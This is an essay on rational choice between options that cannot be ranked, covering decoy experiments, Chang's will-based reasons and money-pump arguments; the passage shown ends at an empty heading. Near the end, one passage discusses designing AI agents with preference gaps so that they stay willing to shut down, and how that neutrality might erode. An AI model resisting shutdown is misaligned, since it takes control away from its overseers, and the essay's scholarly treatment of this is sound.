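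Gerasimou's rule predicts many of these failures. Almost everyone prefers both a fresh apple and a fresh orange to a mouldy orange, so adding a mouldy orange as a decoy doesn't help people choose between the fresh fruits. To favour the fresh orange, a decoy would have to be clearly worse than it but hard to rank against the apple.

This can't explain what Frederick and colleagues found when they changed only how they displayed the odds of gambles. One gamble offered a 73 per cent chance of $12 and another a 28 per cent chance of $33. The decoy offered a 28 per cent chance of $30. When the odds appeared as numbers, adding the decoy raised the share of people choosing the $33 gamble from 21 to 37 per cent. When the odds appeared as shaded areas on a wheel, the share was 34 per cent without the decoy and 35 per cent with it. People rarely chose the decoy in either version, so they apparently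 noticed that it was worse. A person with fixed preferences and a fixed rule should have responded to the decoy the same way in both versions.

Yang and Lynn tested another 91 scenarios. They found a significant attraction effect in 24 per cent of the purely numerical scenarios and 4 per cent of those that used pictures or verbal descriptions, according to *Empirical Validation of the Attraction Effect Using Randomized Field Experiments* (Kato, Hashimoto and Hoshino, 2024). This heavy dependence on numbers is puzzling because animals also show the effect, according to *Preferential attraction effects with visual stimuli* (2023).

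Simonson maintained that the effect still applies, with some caveats, as Lee (2014) reported for Stanford's business school. Defenders also argued that the criticism is weaker for online shops, where people often compare prices and ratings much as they do in a computerised experiment.

*No Evidence of Attraction Effect Among Recommended Options* (Rafai, Babutsidze and colleagues, 2022) tested this on a flight-booking site that normally recommended the cheapest and the fastest flight. Some users also saw a third recommendation, a decoy that was worse than one of these flights in both price and duration, but not worse than the other in both. Across 146,851 searches, the decoy made no detectable difference. About 17 per cent of users selected at least one flight whether or not they saw a decoy. When users saw a decoy, about 2 per cent selected the flight it was meant to favour, and about the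 same share selected the other usual recommendation.

This test was large and realistic, but its decoys were weaker than those in the laboratory. Its decoys already appeared further down the list, so the experiment only made them more prominent. They could also have a better departure time or airline than the favoured flight, in which case it did not dominate them.

Evidence from supermarkets is slightly more favourable. *How decoy options ferment choice biases in real-world consumer decision-making* (Devine, Goulding and colleagues, 2025) analysed 3.6 million wine purchases at a British grocery chain. It examined pairs of popular wines in which one was cheaper and the other had better ratings on the wine app Vivino. When one wine was both cheaper and better rated than the average of the other wines on sale, customers were more likely to choose it over its rival, but the shift was only about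 1 per cent.

Even this small shift may have other causes. For example, shops with different ranges of wine may attract different customers. Devine and colleagues also did not know what was on the shelves, so they inferred it from what customers bought in the same shop on the same day. This means their decoys were mostly wines that somebody wanted. Still, the shift grew as a wine dominated more of the others on sale, as we would expect if decoys were responsible.

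Kato and colleagues ran a randomised experiment on a Japanese site where fans pay artists a monthly subscription. They emailed thousands of artists who offered two plans, encouraging them to add a decoy, a more expensive plan with no extra rewards. Only 4.4 per cent of the artists who received the email added one, compared with 0.9 per cent of the rest. The estimated effect on sales was not quite statistically significant overall (p = 0.054), but it was significant among artists with middling sales.

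The result is hard to take at face value. Kato and colleagues report that sales rose by about 5.7 per cent for the middling artists, but their estimate is 5.75 on a logarithmic scale, which would mean a rise of more than 300-fold. An attraction effect should also mainly move people from the cheaper of the original plans to the more expensive one. But the gain came from more subscribers, with no significant rise in spending per subscriber, so something else may have raised sales.

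### Do decoys matter more when options are hard to rank?

If the effect depends on unresolved conflict, it should be strongest when people have no clear preference. Crosetto and Gaudeul, in *Fast then slow* (2024), found something close to this. Participants tried to choose the option with the highest objective value under time pressure, and could revise their choice. In the first few seconds, they favoured the option that dominated the decoy. As they revised their choices, the effect disappeared or became much smaller, except when they were nearly indifferent between the main options.

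In Simonson's results, students who chose dominating brands tended to have made longer, harder decisions, which suggests that the effect isn't only a hasty mistake. The two findings may be compatible. When there is a right answer, thinking longer can reveal it and remove the decoy's influence. But someone who can't rank two beers may think longer and still find no better reason to choose one than that it beats a third.

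Levav, Kivetz and Cho (2010), in *Motivational Compatibility and Choice Conflict*, tried to increase conflict directly. They had people write about either their hopes or their duties, then described products by attributes that suited one frame of mind or the other. A laptop's speed and memory, for example, suited people thinking about their hopes, while its weight and warranty suited those thinking about their duties. When both attributes suited a person's frame of mind, she should have cared about both and found the trade-off harder. They found that the attraction and compromise effects were both stronger in these cases. In the first experiment, the compromise effect was larger in 21 of 32 comparisons. The evidence is suggestive, but the experiments used brief writing exercises to change what people cared about, and similar priming methods have often failed to replicate.

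The field studies are less clear. Devine and colleagues found that the shift nearly vanished among frequent wine buyers, who probably had more settled preferences. But they may also have relied on their own experience of the wines, which online ratings do not capture. Rafai and colleagues found no effect, whether the cheapest and fastest flights were similar or very different in price and duration. How similar the flights are is a poor guide to how hard the choice is, though, since a traveller may find it easy to choose between two similar flights and struggle with two very different ones.

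Even a stronger effect among close options would not show that gaps cause it, because someone with complete but imprecise preferences is also easier to sway when two options are nearly equal. A better test would combine a decoy with the small-improvement test. Suppose the landlord of flat B lowers the rent slightly. If the woman was indifferent between A and B, she now prefers B, and flat D should no longer lead her to A because there is no tie left to break. If she had a gap, she still can't rank A and B, so under Gerasimou's rule flat D should continue to lead her to A.

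## Can people make one option better by committing to it?

A decoy can give the woman a reason to take flat A, but someone has to add it to her options. Chang argues in *Hard Choices* that the woman can also create a reason herself by committing to one of the flats. Psychologists have long made the similar-sounding claim that people come to prefer whatever they choose. The two claims need different support, because someone can grow to like a flat without having had any more reason to take it.

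### How a commitment would work

Chang distinguishes two kinds of reason. "Given" reasons come from facts about the options or from a person's desires. Flat A's low rent is one. "Will-based" reasons come from the person's own will. A commitment works in four steps:

1. The woman weighs all her given reasons, including any promises she has made.
2. These reasons "run out", because the flats are incommensurable.
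3. She puts her will behind some feature of one flat, such as the money that flat A would save her.
4. That feature now gives her an additional reason to take flat A, and her reasons taken together may favour it.

The third step is an act of will, which is different from believing that saving money is important or wanting it more. Chang (2013), in *Commitments, Reasons, and the Will*, compares it to giving a word a meaning. A lecturer can decide that "glig" means "clearly written, interesting, and insightful", and from then on it does, at least for her. Chang thinks a person can will something to be a reason in the same way. A commitment differs from a promise because nobody else needs to know about it. Chang's main example is Harry, a man in hospital. Before you commit to him, his full bedpan is the nurses' problem, but afterwards you may see it as a reason to empty it yourself.

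Given reasons always take priority, so when they favour one option, no commitment can reverse the verdict. Committing to a flat that is worse than A on both counts would not give the woman most reason to choose it. Chang uses this limit to answer an objection that the philosopher G. A. Cohen raised against other will-based theories of reasons, which seem to let a Mafioso give himself sufficient reason to shoot his rival's kneecaps just by willing it. A commitment to flat A changes which flat the woman has most reason to choose, but strictly speaking it does not make A a better flat, because the rent and location stay the same.

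Instead of committing, she could "drift" into flat A because it is the easiest to arrange or because her parents would approve, without putting her will behind any of its features. Chang remarks that "law schools are populated with drifters", but she considers drifting rational too.

### Raz gives the will a smaller job

Raz also thinks that the will settles such choices, but only by selecting one of the eligible options, not by creating reasons. Elson, in *What Does Incommensurability Tell Us About Agency?*, gives the example of five takeaway restaurants in Reading that are incommensurable with one another but better than all the others. The diner uses reason to rule out the others and the will to select one of the five.

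Suppose a friend asks the woman why she took flat A over flat B. On Raz's view, she can point to the rent, but she has to admit that B would have been just as reasonable. On Chang's view, once she commits to A, she may have more reason to take A than B, and taking B while still committed to A would then be a mistake.

Chang accuses Raz of counting the same thing twice. In Raz's example, someone cannot rank a pear against a banana but wants the pear. Raz denies that wanting the pear is a reason that bears on the comparison, but he lets it justify taking the pear once the comparison has failed. Chang replies that if wanting the pear matters, it should have counted in the comparison, and if it doesn't, bringing it in later changes the question.

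Chang faces a similar charge, because the money that flat A would save already counted in its favour before the woman committed to it. In *Voluntarist reasons and the sources of normativity*, Chang answers that one fact can provide two reasons if they have different sources, much as an apple can exert both a gravitational and an electromagnetic force on another object. The answer is consistent, but it will only satisfy someone who already accepts that the will is a source of reasons. Raz can avoid the charge more easily, because if the will merely selects an option, it adds no weight to either side and nothing is counted twice.

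Chang thinks that an act of will can leave the chooser with more reason for one option, and Raz doesn't, so Boot goes too far in seeing no difference between their views of the will. Boot's point about groups is stronger. A person who chooses between two careers may be deciding who she wants to be, whereas a government choosing between economic growth and the environment usually has no shared will with which to commit to either. Chang suggests that institutions such as the judiciary can create reasons of this kind. That may be true of a court with an agreed way of reaching decisions, but it doesn't help citizens who disagree.

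### Why think that the will creates reasons?

One of Chang's arguments compares choosing a career with choosing dinner. Someone deciding between becoming a philosopher and a trapeze artist may, after long investigation, be practically certain that their reasons have run out. It would still seem a mistake to pick one arbitrarily, and sensible to keep thinking. If they were equally certain about a choice between chicken pot pie and roasted squab for dinner, more thought would be a waste of time. If deliberation only uncovers reasons that already exist, it should be pointless in both cases. Chang concludes that people who keep deliberating about a career are creating reasons, and so making themselves into a particular kind of person. Few people define themselves by what they eat for dinner, though a great chef might.

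Elson offers a simpler explanation, that deliberation has drawbacks and benefits like any other activity. Before a trip to Texas, he found the cheapest travel insurance that met his standards and then kept looking, although he expected to end up buying that policy, and did. The extra search reassured him that he was not wasting money. So it can be rational to keep deliberating even when one option already seems best. It can also be irrational to keep deliberating between incommensurable options. If one bunch of bananas is slightly riper and less bruised and the other is bigger, nobody should weigh them and take notes before choosing. Elson infers that incommensurability has no general connection to whether further thought is rational, so we don't need the creation of reasons to explain such a connection.

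Chang anticipates part of this. She argues that someone who is practically certain that her reasons have run out should not go over them again, and that the importance of a career can't change how the reasons for and against it compare. Elson responds with the example of a prisoner who is certain that hitting a guard with a flowerpot is a better plan than locking him in the bathroom, but who has to wait an hour. The prisoner would hardly be irrational to spend the hour thinking it over. This example is weaker than the bananas, because the prisoner is mostly planning how to carry out a decision he has already made. But Elson doesn't need the example. The argument requires only that importance makes further thought worth the time, even if it doesn't affect how the reasons compare.

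Elson concedes that it would be perverse to keep deliberating between options known to be exactly equal. He thinks people almost never face such options, except with identical items, such as cans of the same beans.

The experiments on deferral and coin tosses fit Elson's explanation better than Chang's. People put off important decisions more than unimportant ones whether or not the options conflict, and fewer accept a coin toss when more is at stake. Still, Elson's objection removes only one argument for will-based reasons and does not show that no such reasons exist.

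A second argument starts from the fact that committing to Harry seems to give you reasons you did not have before. Chang argues that no belief, desire or intention can explain this, since you cannot acquire a reason to give Harry a kidney merely by intending to give him one. She also rejects the idea that a general rule creates the reason, as a rule about promises might. She argues that to commit is to will something to be a reason, which presupposes that willing can make it one. If a rule created the reason instead, that presupposition would be false, and no clear-headed person could commit to anything. In *Do We Have Normative Powers?* (2020), Chang adds that a rule would not leave our reasons up to us in any special way. A promise would give a traveller a reason in the same way that a boulder falling onto her path gives her a reason to swerve.

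Much of this depends on describing commitment as an act of will. Someone who thinks of commitment as affection, shared history and a settled intention can explain why the bedpan matters without appealing to a special power. Elson also points out that a promise changes the facts, whereas Chang claims that a person can change how much the same facts count. Adding that the power only works once given reasons have run out does little to reassure a sceptic who is troubled by that claim. The comparison with "glig" doesn't help much either, because a new word has no meaning until someone gives it one, but it is far from obvious that anyone can decide how important rent is.

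### What she wills, she can unwill

Suppose the woman commits to flat A on Monday because it would save her money, but on Tuesday finds that she would rather commit to flat B for its location. She no longer has her will-based reason for choosing A, though she could restore it on Wednesday by committing to A again. A reason that she can drop so easily does not seem able to settle which flat she should choose.

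Chang agrees that a person can undo a commitment, "even in the next moment", but she denies that this is always easy. If you commit to Harry, he will probably come to rely on you, and you may owe him something even after your will has changed. Your original reasons for committing may also remain. Chang thinks that a commitment nobody relies on, such as a teenager's devotion to a distant celebrity, should be easy to give up.

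This works better for marriages than for flats. Before the woman signs a lease, nobody relies on her commitment. Once she signs, she is bound to flat A, but she would be equally bound if she had chosen it by tossing a coin. In both cases a given reason makes it harder to leave. Chang accepts this when she distinguishes commitments from "resolute choice", in which a person adopts a plan that binds her later. A commitment might therefore justify taking flat A today, but it can't explain why the woman should stick to it if her will changes.

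### Is incommensurability what makes these choices hard?

If the woman knows that neither flat is better, she knows she can't choose the worse one, which should be a relief. She may be distressed because she has to give up something that the other flat can't replace, and people face such losses even when they can rank their options. Conversely, the bananas are incommensurable but easy to choose between. If incommensurability isn't what makes a choice hard, committing to an option may not make it easier.

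Chang can reply that she uses "hard" in a special sense. *Hard Choices* excludes choices that are merely painful, and counts a choice between two toaster ovens as hard if the reasons run out, even if no one worries much about it. This definition protects her account of what makes a choice hard, but it makes people's agony over careers poor evidence for will-based reasons, because that agony may have other causes.

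### If reasons depend on desires

Reason internalists hold that all of a person's reasons rest on her desires. Wang (2024) argues in *An internalist approach to hard choices* that, if this is right, the woman facing a hard choice wants neither flat more than the other, but doesn't want them equally either. On this view, deliberation can give her more reason to take flat A only by making her want A more.

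Elson thinks people can sometimes bring this about by ordinary means. Someone who wants a stronger reason to eat vegan food might vividly imagine industrial farming, though the effect is hard to predict, since animal farmers know the methods well and are not usually vegan. He thinks it would be fine for the woman to strengthen her desire for either flat, because it is unclear which one she has most reason to take. But a smoker who has most reason to quit should not dwell on how horrible withdrawal will be. Elson doubts that having to choose is enough to produce a desire, because he often takes an option without forming a desire for it. Experiments can test whether this is true of most people.

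### Does choosing change what people like?

In 1956, the psychologist Jack Brehm asked women to rate household products, choose one of two to keep, and then rate the products again. The women tended to rate the chosen product higher than before and the rejected one lower. Psychologists repeated this "free-choice" experiment for decades and usually explained the result as a way of reducing the discomfort of turning down something good.

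In 2010, Chen and Risen showed that the same result could appear even if nobody's preferences changed. Ratings measure liking imperfectly, and a person's choice reveals something about her liking that the ratings missed. Suppose her true liking for any snack is equally likely to be 4 or 6, and each rating is equally likely to be one point too high or one point too low. She rates both popcorn and crisps at 5. Each snack could be a 4 or a 6, so there are four equally likely cases. She chooses the one she truly likes more, or picks at random if she likes them equally.

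| True liking (popcorn, crisps) | Chosen snack | Rejected snack |
|---|---|---|
| 6, 6 | 6 | 6 |
| 6, 4 | 6 | 4 |
| 4, 6 | 6 | 4 |
| 4, 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Average | 5.5 | 4.5 |

When she rates the snacks again, the errors average zero, so the chosen snack scores 5.5 on average and the rejected one 4.5. The ratings now differ by one point, although her tastes haven't changed.

Researchers can correct for this by having a second group rate everything twice before choosing. In the example, this group would show the same one-point gap between the snack they later choose and the one they reject, but their choice comes too late to have caused it. Any effect of choosing is the amount by which the gap is larger in the group that chose after the first rating and before the second. Researchers can also use choices that can't reveal existing tastes. Sharot and colleagues (2010) led people to believe they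 were choosing between holiday destinations flashed too briefly to see, when the screen had shown only meaningless symbols. People still rated the destinations they had supposedly chosen more highly afterwards.

*Choice changes preferences, not merely reflects them* (Enisman, Shpitzer and Kleiman, 2021), a meta-analysis of studies with these corrections, found an average effect of about 0.4 standard deviations, which psychologists usually regard as small to moderate. Chen and Risen were right about the flaw in the older experiments, but choosing does seem to change preferences somewhat.

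In *Hard decisions shape the neural coding of preferences* (2019), Katharina Voigt and colleagues investigated whether the value people place on options starts to change while they are still deciding. Popular Science describes the experiment in *When faced with tough choices, your brain secretly tips the scales*. The researchers gave 22 hungry participants four Australian dollars each and had them bid on nearly 300 snacks. Participants then chose between snacks they had valued equally, while the researchers tracked their eye movements and brain activity, and then bid again. On average, someone who had bid $3.00 on both popcorn and Pringles and then chose the popcorn would later bid $3.10 for the popcorn and $2.50 for the Pringles. People looked about 60 milliseconds longer at the snack they went on to choose. Voigt could sometimes predict which snack would gain in value from people's gaze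 and brain activity during the decision.

The evidence about timing is suggestive, but a person may look longer at a snack because she already likes it slightly more than her bid showed. Her gaze, choice and later bid would then reflect a preference she already had. Equal bids also don't show that the snacks were incommensurable, because people may have been indifferent between them. A small-improvement test could have distinguished indifference from incommensurability.

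Voigt told Popular Science that hard decisions no longer scare her, because she will end up liking whatever she chooses. In her results, though, the rejected snack lost five times as much value as the chosen one gained, so people seem mainly to have come to care less about what they gave up.

These experiments show that people's valuations shift in favour of what they chose. They cannot show that this shift creates a reason of the kind Chang has in mind, because she does not equate commitment with liking. In one of her examples, a wife remains committed to a husband she despises. Chang mentions research that found different brain activity when people chose by external reasons than when they chose by something internal, and she sees this as a possible neurological basis for her view. But Raz would also expect a difference, since he too thinks the will takes over when reasons leave several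 options open.

Internalists can conclude more from the experiments. On their view, if the woman's desire for flat A grows while she is deciding, she gains a reason to take it, though the cause may be as trivial as which photograph she looked at longest. If the desire grows only after she has moved in, it gives her a reason to stay, but it can't have been her reason for signing the lease.

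## Which of these ways of deciding are rational, and which can be exploited?

If the woman chooses between flats A and B only once, she can't choose wrongly by her own standards, because neither flat is worse than the other. She may toss a coin, follow a decoy or commit to one of them. She can go wrong when she makes several choices in a row, because choices that are each reasonable can add up to a loss.

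Economists and philosophers look for such losses with a money pump, a series of trades that are each acceptable to the decision-maker but together leave it with something worse than it started with. Suppose the woman has a lease on A+, which is flat A at a slightly lower rent. The letting agent offers to swap it for B. She can't rank A+ against B, so she may accept. He then offers to swap B for A at the full rent. She can't rank these two either, so she may accept again. She would then be renting flat A for more than she paid at the start.

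The woman's preferences don't force her to lose, because she had just as much reason to refuse either swap as to accept it. Someone who prefers A to B, B to C and C to A is in a worse position, because her preferences require her to accept every swap and even to pay for it. Gaps in preferences only make the loss possible, so a swindler can't rely on exploiting people who have them. If the woman stops after the first swap, he has exchanged B for A+ and may have gained nothing.

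She can also protect herself by looking ahead. If she knows that both offers are coming, she can see that accepting the first might leave her with B, which is no better than A+, or with A, which is worse. She has nothing to gain, so she may as well keep A+. But looking ahead doesn't help against offers she doesn't expect. *Clumps and Pumps*, a reply to Peterson's 2007 money-pump arguments, makes every offer a surprise, because otherwise her mistake might be knowingly starting a losing series rather than having the preferences she has.

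### Does choosing at random help?

Suppose the woman tosses a fair coin whenever she can't rank two flats. She keeps A+ half the time, swaps it for B and stops there a quarter of the time, and loses by swapping again and ending up with A the other quarter. If the letting agent can start each round with her holding A+, her chance of losing at least once in n rounds is 1 − (3/4)ⁿ, which is 76 per cent after five rounds.

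This seems to contradict a claim that Reuter and Messerli attribute to Peterson. In his version of the pump, the agent moves from A+ to B and from B to A, then pays a small sum to get A+ back. Someone who always accepts will repeat this cycle until her money runs out, but someone who decides at random supposedly escapes. If the offers keep coming, though, she also keeps losing money, only more slowly. With a fair coin, it takes two offers on average to move her from A+ to B, two more to move her from B to A, and one to sell her A+ again, so she pays once in every five offers instead of once in every three.

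Peterson seems to have known that random choosers can lose. In *The Dimensions of Consequentialism*, he proposes that when moral considerations conflict, people should choose at random, giving each act a probability that reflects its "moral force". According to Bader's review of the book, Peterson dismisses the money-pump objection because it would also count against standard expected utility theory, since even someone who follows that theory is certain to lose everything over an infinite series of gambles.

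Bader replies that the objection doesn't need an infinite series. A single round gives the coin-tosser a chance of losing and no chance of gaining, so she would do better to keep what she has whenever she can't rank the options. This is a good reason not to toss a coin at every new offer, but it doesn't apply when she has neither flat and needs one, because then she has nothing to keep.

Always keeping what she has protects her from losses, but it can also make her miss gains. Suppose she has flat A and could swap it for B, then swap B for A+, which is the same flat as A at a discount. She can't rank A against B, so she refuses the first swap and never gets the discount.

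### How decoys make the loss certain

The letting agent can do better if the woman follows the partially dominant rule, under which she takes a flat that beats at least one other on the menu and is beaten by none. He needs two menus, each with a decoy. The table gives the scores at the three weights she considers reasonable.

| Weight on cheapness | A+ (8.2, 5) | B (5, 8) | Decoy for B (4.8, 7.8) | A (8, 5) | Decoy for A (7.8, 4.8) |
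|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 6.28 | 6.8 | 6.6 | 6.2 | 6.0 |
| 0.5 | 6.6 | 6.5 | 6.3 | 6.5 | 6.3 |
| 0.6 | 6.92 | 6.2 | 6.0 | 6.8 | 6.6 |

She again starts with A+. The letting agent shows her B and the decoy for B. B beats this decoy at every weight, but A+ loses to it at 0.4. No option beats A+ or B at every weight, but of the two only B beats another option at every weight, so she swaps A+ for B. He then shows her A and its decoy, flat D. As before, this decoy favours A, so she swaps B for A. Someone who follows this rule loses every time, compared with a quarter of the time for the coin-tosser.

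He can repeat the trick, raising flat A's rent slightly each round and using decoys that are only just worse than the flats they support. He has to stop when A's cheapness falls to about 7, because below that she prefers B. If he also makes B a little worse each round, he can continue for longer.

Gerasimou (2012), in *Asymmetric Dominance, Deferral and Status Quo Bias in a Theory of Choice*, uses a similar rule to show how decoys can overcome people's tendency to stick with what they have. Under such a rule, the woman ignores a plain offer to swap A+ for B, but adding the decoy gives her a reason to switch.

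This example is hypothetical. The experiments on decoys tested separate choices rather than series of trades, and several of them found no effect. The scheme also fails if she anticipates it. The decoys make her later choice predictable, so she would know that accepting B means ending up with A, and she would keep A+.

### Remembering what she turned down

Both schemes fail if the woman follows a simple rule of never taking an option worse than one she has already turned down. When she swaps A+ for B, she turns down A+. A is worse than A+, so she refuses A and keeps B, whether or not the letting agent shows a decoy beside A. She only has to remember past offers, not predict future ones, so the agent gains nothing by surprising her.

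She can always obey this rule as long as she can keep the flat she has. Whenever she accepts a flat, it is not worse than any flat she rejects then or rejected earlier, so the rule always allows her to keep it.

The rule needs an exception. Suppose she turns down A+ for B, and then the owner of B sells it before she can move in. If A is the only flat left, it would be absurd for her to go homeless because she once refused a slightly cheaper flat. The rule should apply only when she has another option that isn't worse than anything available or anything she has turned down.

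In 2005, the economist Michael Mandler discussed agents who look back at their earlier choices in this way. The philosopher Elliott Thornley defends such a policy in *There are no coherence theorems*. The paper responds to a belief among AI safety researchers that sufficiently advanced AI agents will satisfy the axioms of expected utility theory, including completeness. Thornley points out that money-pump arguments, unlike theorems, depend on substantive assumptions about how agents behave, and thinks that one crucial assumption is probably false.

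An agent that looks back at the options it has turned down can still miss a sure gain. The woman who could trade A for B and then B for A+ may stay with A, since she has never turned down A+. *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, by Sami Petersen, distinguishes two standards. An agent is unexploitable if its preferences can't compel it to accept a sure loss. It is opportunistic if it never accepts a sure loss or passes up a sure gain. To be opportunistic, the woman has to compare whole plans before she starts and rule out keeping A, because the plan that ends with A+ is better.

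### Can anyone force her to lose?

Philosophers who think that gaps are irrational have tried to build a money pump that forces a person with gaps to lose. In a version with flats, the woman has A+, and the letting agent makes her up to four offers, stopping as soon as she accepts one.

1. He offers flat A, which has a slightly higher rent than A+.
2. He offers flat A−, with a still higher rent and a cheapness score of 7.8.
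3. He offers flat B.
4. He offers flat B−, which is like B but scores only 7.8 for location.

She would keep A+ by refusing all four offers, but reasoning backward from the last offer can lead her to accept the first. She can't rank B− against A+, so she might accept the fourth offer. Refusing B at the third offer could therefore leave her with B−, which is worse than B, or A+, which is no better than B. If she is cautious, she accepts B. Her choice at the second offer is then effectively between A− and B. She can't rank these either, so she might accept A−. Refusing A at the first offer could therefore leave her with A−, which is worse than A, or B, which is no better than A. If she is cautious, she accepts A and pays extra for a flat she could have kept on better terms.

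She could refuse four times instead. She accepts the first offer only because she doesn't trust herself with the later ones. But if she follows the rule of looking back, she can trust herself, because she won't accept A− after refusing A, or B− after refusing B. If she refuses the first offer, she can then end up only with A+ or B. Neither is worse than A, so she has no reason to pay.

Defenders of the argument would answer that she isn't justified in following this rule, because what she ought to choose depends only on the options she still has. By the time she considers B−, B is no longer available, so they would say that her earlier refusal of B gives her no reason to refuse B−.

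### Should past options matter?

*Seeming incomparability and rational choice* (Yan, 2022) presents this as a conflict between principles. Suppose Anna and Beth have the same tastes. Anna turned down A+ for B, and Beth turned down a slightly better version of B for A. Each can now keep her flat or swap, so both are choosing between A and B. If it is a mistake to end up with something worse than what one turned down, Anna has to choose B and Beth has to choose A. But if only the flats on offer matter, Anna and Beth can't be required to choose differently.

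Yan concludes that neither of them makes a mistake by swapping. In Yan's view, basing the decision on the past commits the sunk cost fallacy. Someone who has dug half a canal should decide whether to finish it as if nature had dug the first half. Anna may use her earlier refusal to break the deadlock, as she might use a coin, but she doesn't have to. She can money-pump herself and be no less rational than someone who refuses to swap.

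*Seeming Incomparability and Rational Choice* argues that calling each swap rational but the pair irrational leaves Anna without clear advice when she is offered A. If the verdict on the pair can overrule the verdict on the single swap, what she did earlier matters after all. If it can't, the verdict on the pair makes no difference to what she should do. If neither takes priority, she has two conflicting answers. Yan compares Anna's earlier and later selves with the players in a prisoner's dilemma, who can each choose rationally and still reach a result that is worse for both.

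The sunk-cost objection is weaker here than in the case of the canal. Someone who finishes a worthless canal because of the money already spent chooses a worse option over a better one. Looking back only helps Anna decide between flats she can't rank, so it never requires her to do that. Yan accepts that deciding this way is permissible, which is enough for anyone who wants to avoid losses.

Yan's position also does little to help those who think gaps are irrational. The woman can avoid the loss if the past can count. If it can't, and every step was reasonable, it isn't clear why the loss should count against her preferences. To show that it does, they must also assume that a losing series always contains a mistake, and that the mistake here lies in her first step or in the gap itself. Each assumption has some appeal, but the argument needs all of them.

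In *Pick the sugar*, Bradley discusses a puzzle by Brian Hedden that has the same structure but no swindler. On Monday you put $50 into one of two boxes. One holds tickets for a safari and the other tickets for a scuba-diving holiday, and you can't rank the two holidays, even if one comes with the $50. On Tuesday you take one of the boxes. It seems silly to put the money in the safari box and then take the scuba box, because you could have gone diving with $50 in your pocket. But on Tuesday you can't rank a safari with $50 against diving without it.

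Bradley thinks that preferences can have gaps and that leaving the money behind is a mistake, and so rejects the principle that an option is permissible whenever nothing available is better. A plan made on Monday could rule out the scuba box, but critics object that a past plan shouldn't count unless it changes what you now prefer. Bradley favors a solution that builds on Chang's idea of commitment, in which choosing changes the chooser's state of mind. On related views, putting the money in the safari box means adopting one of the complete rankings you consider reasonable, which you still hold on Tuesday. This answers the objection about plans, but has the drawback that your preferences no longer have a gap between the two boxes.

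### Does the defence fill in the gaps?

The same worry applies to the rule of looking back. The woman can't rank B against any version of flat A with a cheapness score between 7 and 9.5. Suppose she is offered a version that scores 9.4 and turns it down for B. The rule now requires her to refuse every version below 9.4 for as long as she can keep B. One arbitrary pick therefore settles her choices across almost the whole range, and to an observer she looks like someone who gives cheapness a weight of 0.4 and simply prefers B.

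This doesn't harm her by her own standards, because 0.4 is one of the weights she considers reasonable. She may still think neither flat is better. But a choice she made on a whim now governs many later ones, and she might have picked more carefully if she had known. She can limit the effect by dropping the rule when she learns something new or her tastes change.

The drift matters more when someone wants the gap for its own sake. Petersen's proposal is partly meant for AI agents that should remain willing to shut down. The hope is that an agent with a gap between being shut down and carrying on would not spend resources to influence which happens. A comment under *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* objects that Petersen's rule only moves the drift to the start, because the agent somehow selects a plan when it is switched on and from then on acts as though it had complete preferences. This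 consistency benefits a tenant, but it may defeat the purpose for a designer who wants lasting neutrality. Proving that an agent can't be exploited therefore doesn't show that its gaps will continue to affect what it does.

### Sweetened gambles

Gaps cause a different problem when the woman doesn't know which flat she is choosing. In *Take the sugar*, Hare (2010) considers someone who can't rank two items, and still can't when either is made slightly better, or "sweetened". Suppose the letting agent tosses a fair coin to decide which flat's lease goes in the left-hand envelope and which goes in the right-hand one. He then adds a small discount to the lease on the left. Should she take the left-hand envelope?

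If the coin lands heads, the left-hand envelope contains A+ and the right-hand one contains B. If it lands tails, the left-hand envelope contains B+ (a discounted B that scores 5.2 for cheapness) and the right-hand one contains A.

| Weight on cheapness | Left if heads (A+) | Right if heads (B) | Left if tails (B+) | Right if tails (A) | Left on average | Right on average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
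| 0.4 | 6.28 | 6.8 | 6.88 | 6.2 | 6.58 | 6.5 |
| 0.5 | 6.6 | 6.5 | 6.6 | 6.5 | 6.6 | 6.5 |
| 0.6 | 6.92 | 6.2 | 6.32 | 6.8 | 6.62 | 6.5 |

The left-hand envelope has the higher average at every weight, because it offers the same chance of each flat plus a discount. But she also knows that if she opened both envelopes, she couldn't rank their contents, however the coin had landed. Why, then, should she prefer the left-hand one now?

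The case for taking the discount seems stronger. Without it, each envelope gives her an even chance of A or B, and it is hard to see why she should care which side of the coin brings her which flat. If she doesn't care, any improvement to the left-hand envelope should make her prefer it. Someone who rejects this conclusion has to say that she can't rank even the undiscounted envelopes, though they offer the same chances of the same flats. Her expectation about full information is also weaker evidence than it looks, because a person who knew the contents would be unable to rank the flats, which is different from finding the envelopes equally good.

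Hare's own rule, "prospectism", permits an option if it has the highest average score on at least one reasonable weighting. Here it requires her to take the left-hand envelope, which has the higher average score on every reasonable weighting. But the rule lets her change the weighting between choices, so she may swap A+ for B using a weight of 0.4, then swap B for A using a weight of 0.6. Peterson (2015), in *Prospectism and the weak money pump argument*, objects that the rule lets people make choices they know will lead to a sure loss. *Ensemble prospectism* (2017) responds with a refinement that uses all the complete rankings compatible with a person's preferences. Adding the rule of looking back would also prevent the loss, without changing Hare's advice about the envelopes.

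### When waiting pays

Unlike a single pick, a single decision to wait can be a mistake. Schelling made this mistake when he bought neither encyclopedia. If the woman's present home is worse than both flats, her inability to rank them doesn't justify staying there for good.

A delay is worthwhile if it is likely enough to bring news that changes her choice. Suppose she is about to sign for flat A but could first wait a week for a report on local building plans. The report has a one in five chance of revealing a new road that would cut A's location score from 5 to 2. A would then score 4.4, 5.0 and 5.6 at the three weights, and B would be better by 2.4, 1.5 and 0.6. Multiplying these differences by one fifth gives the report a value of 0.48, 0.30 or 0.12, depending on the weight. If the delay makes her worse off by less than 0.12 points, waiting is better at every weight. If it makes her worse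 off by more than 0.48, signing now is better at every weight. In between, she can't rank waiting against signing either.

Minor news is worth less to her than to someone who is indifferent, because a fact about the rent will settle her choice only if it moves A's cheapness score below 7 or above 9.5. She should wait for news that could settle the choice and ignore the rest.

If no new information is coming, paying to wait leaves her with the same two flats and less money. A letting agent who charged a weekly fee to hold both flats could keep collecting it as long as she hoped a preference would appear. That hope can be reasonable at first, as it was for many of Dohmen and Gerasimou's subjects. But she should set a limit in advance, because one more week's fee will always seem small compared with the importance of the decision.

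### Picking once

Once waiting is no longer useful, picking is a rational way to choose between the flats. It takes no time and can't leave her with the worse one. She risks being exploited if she picks again at each new offer, as the coin-tosser did, but she can avoid this by sticking to her first pick or by remembering what she turned down.

She should also pick only among flats that no other flat beats. Bader notes that Peterson's weighted randomising breaks this limit. Under it, an act that produces slightly less good than another is still almost right, so it could be chosen even when no values conflict and the better act is obvious.

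### Steered, or worse off?

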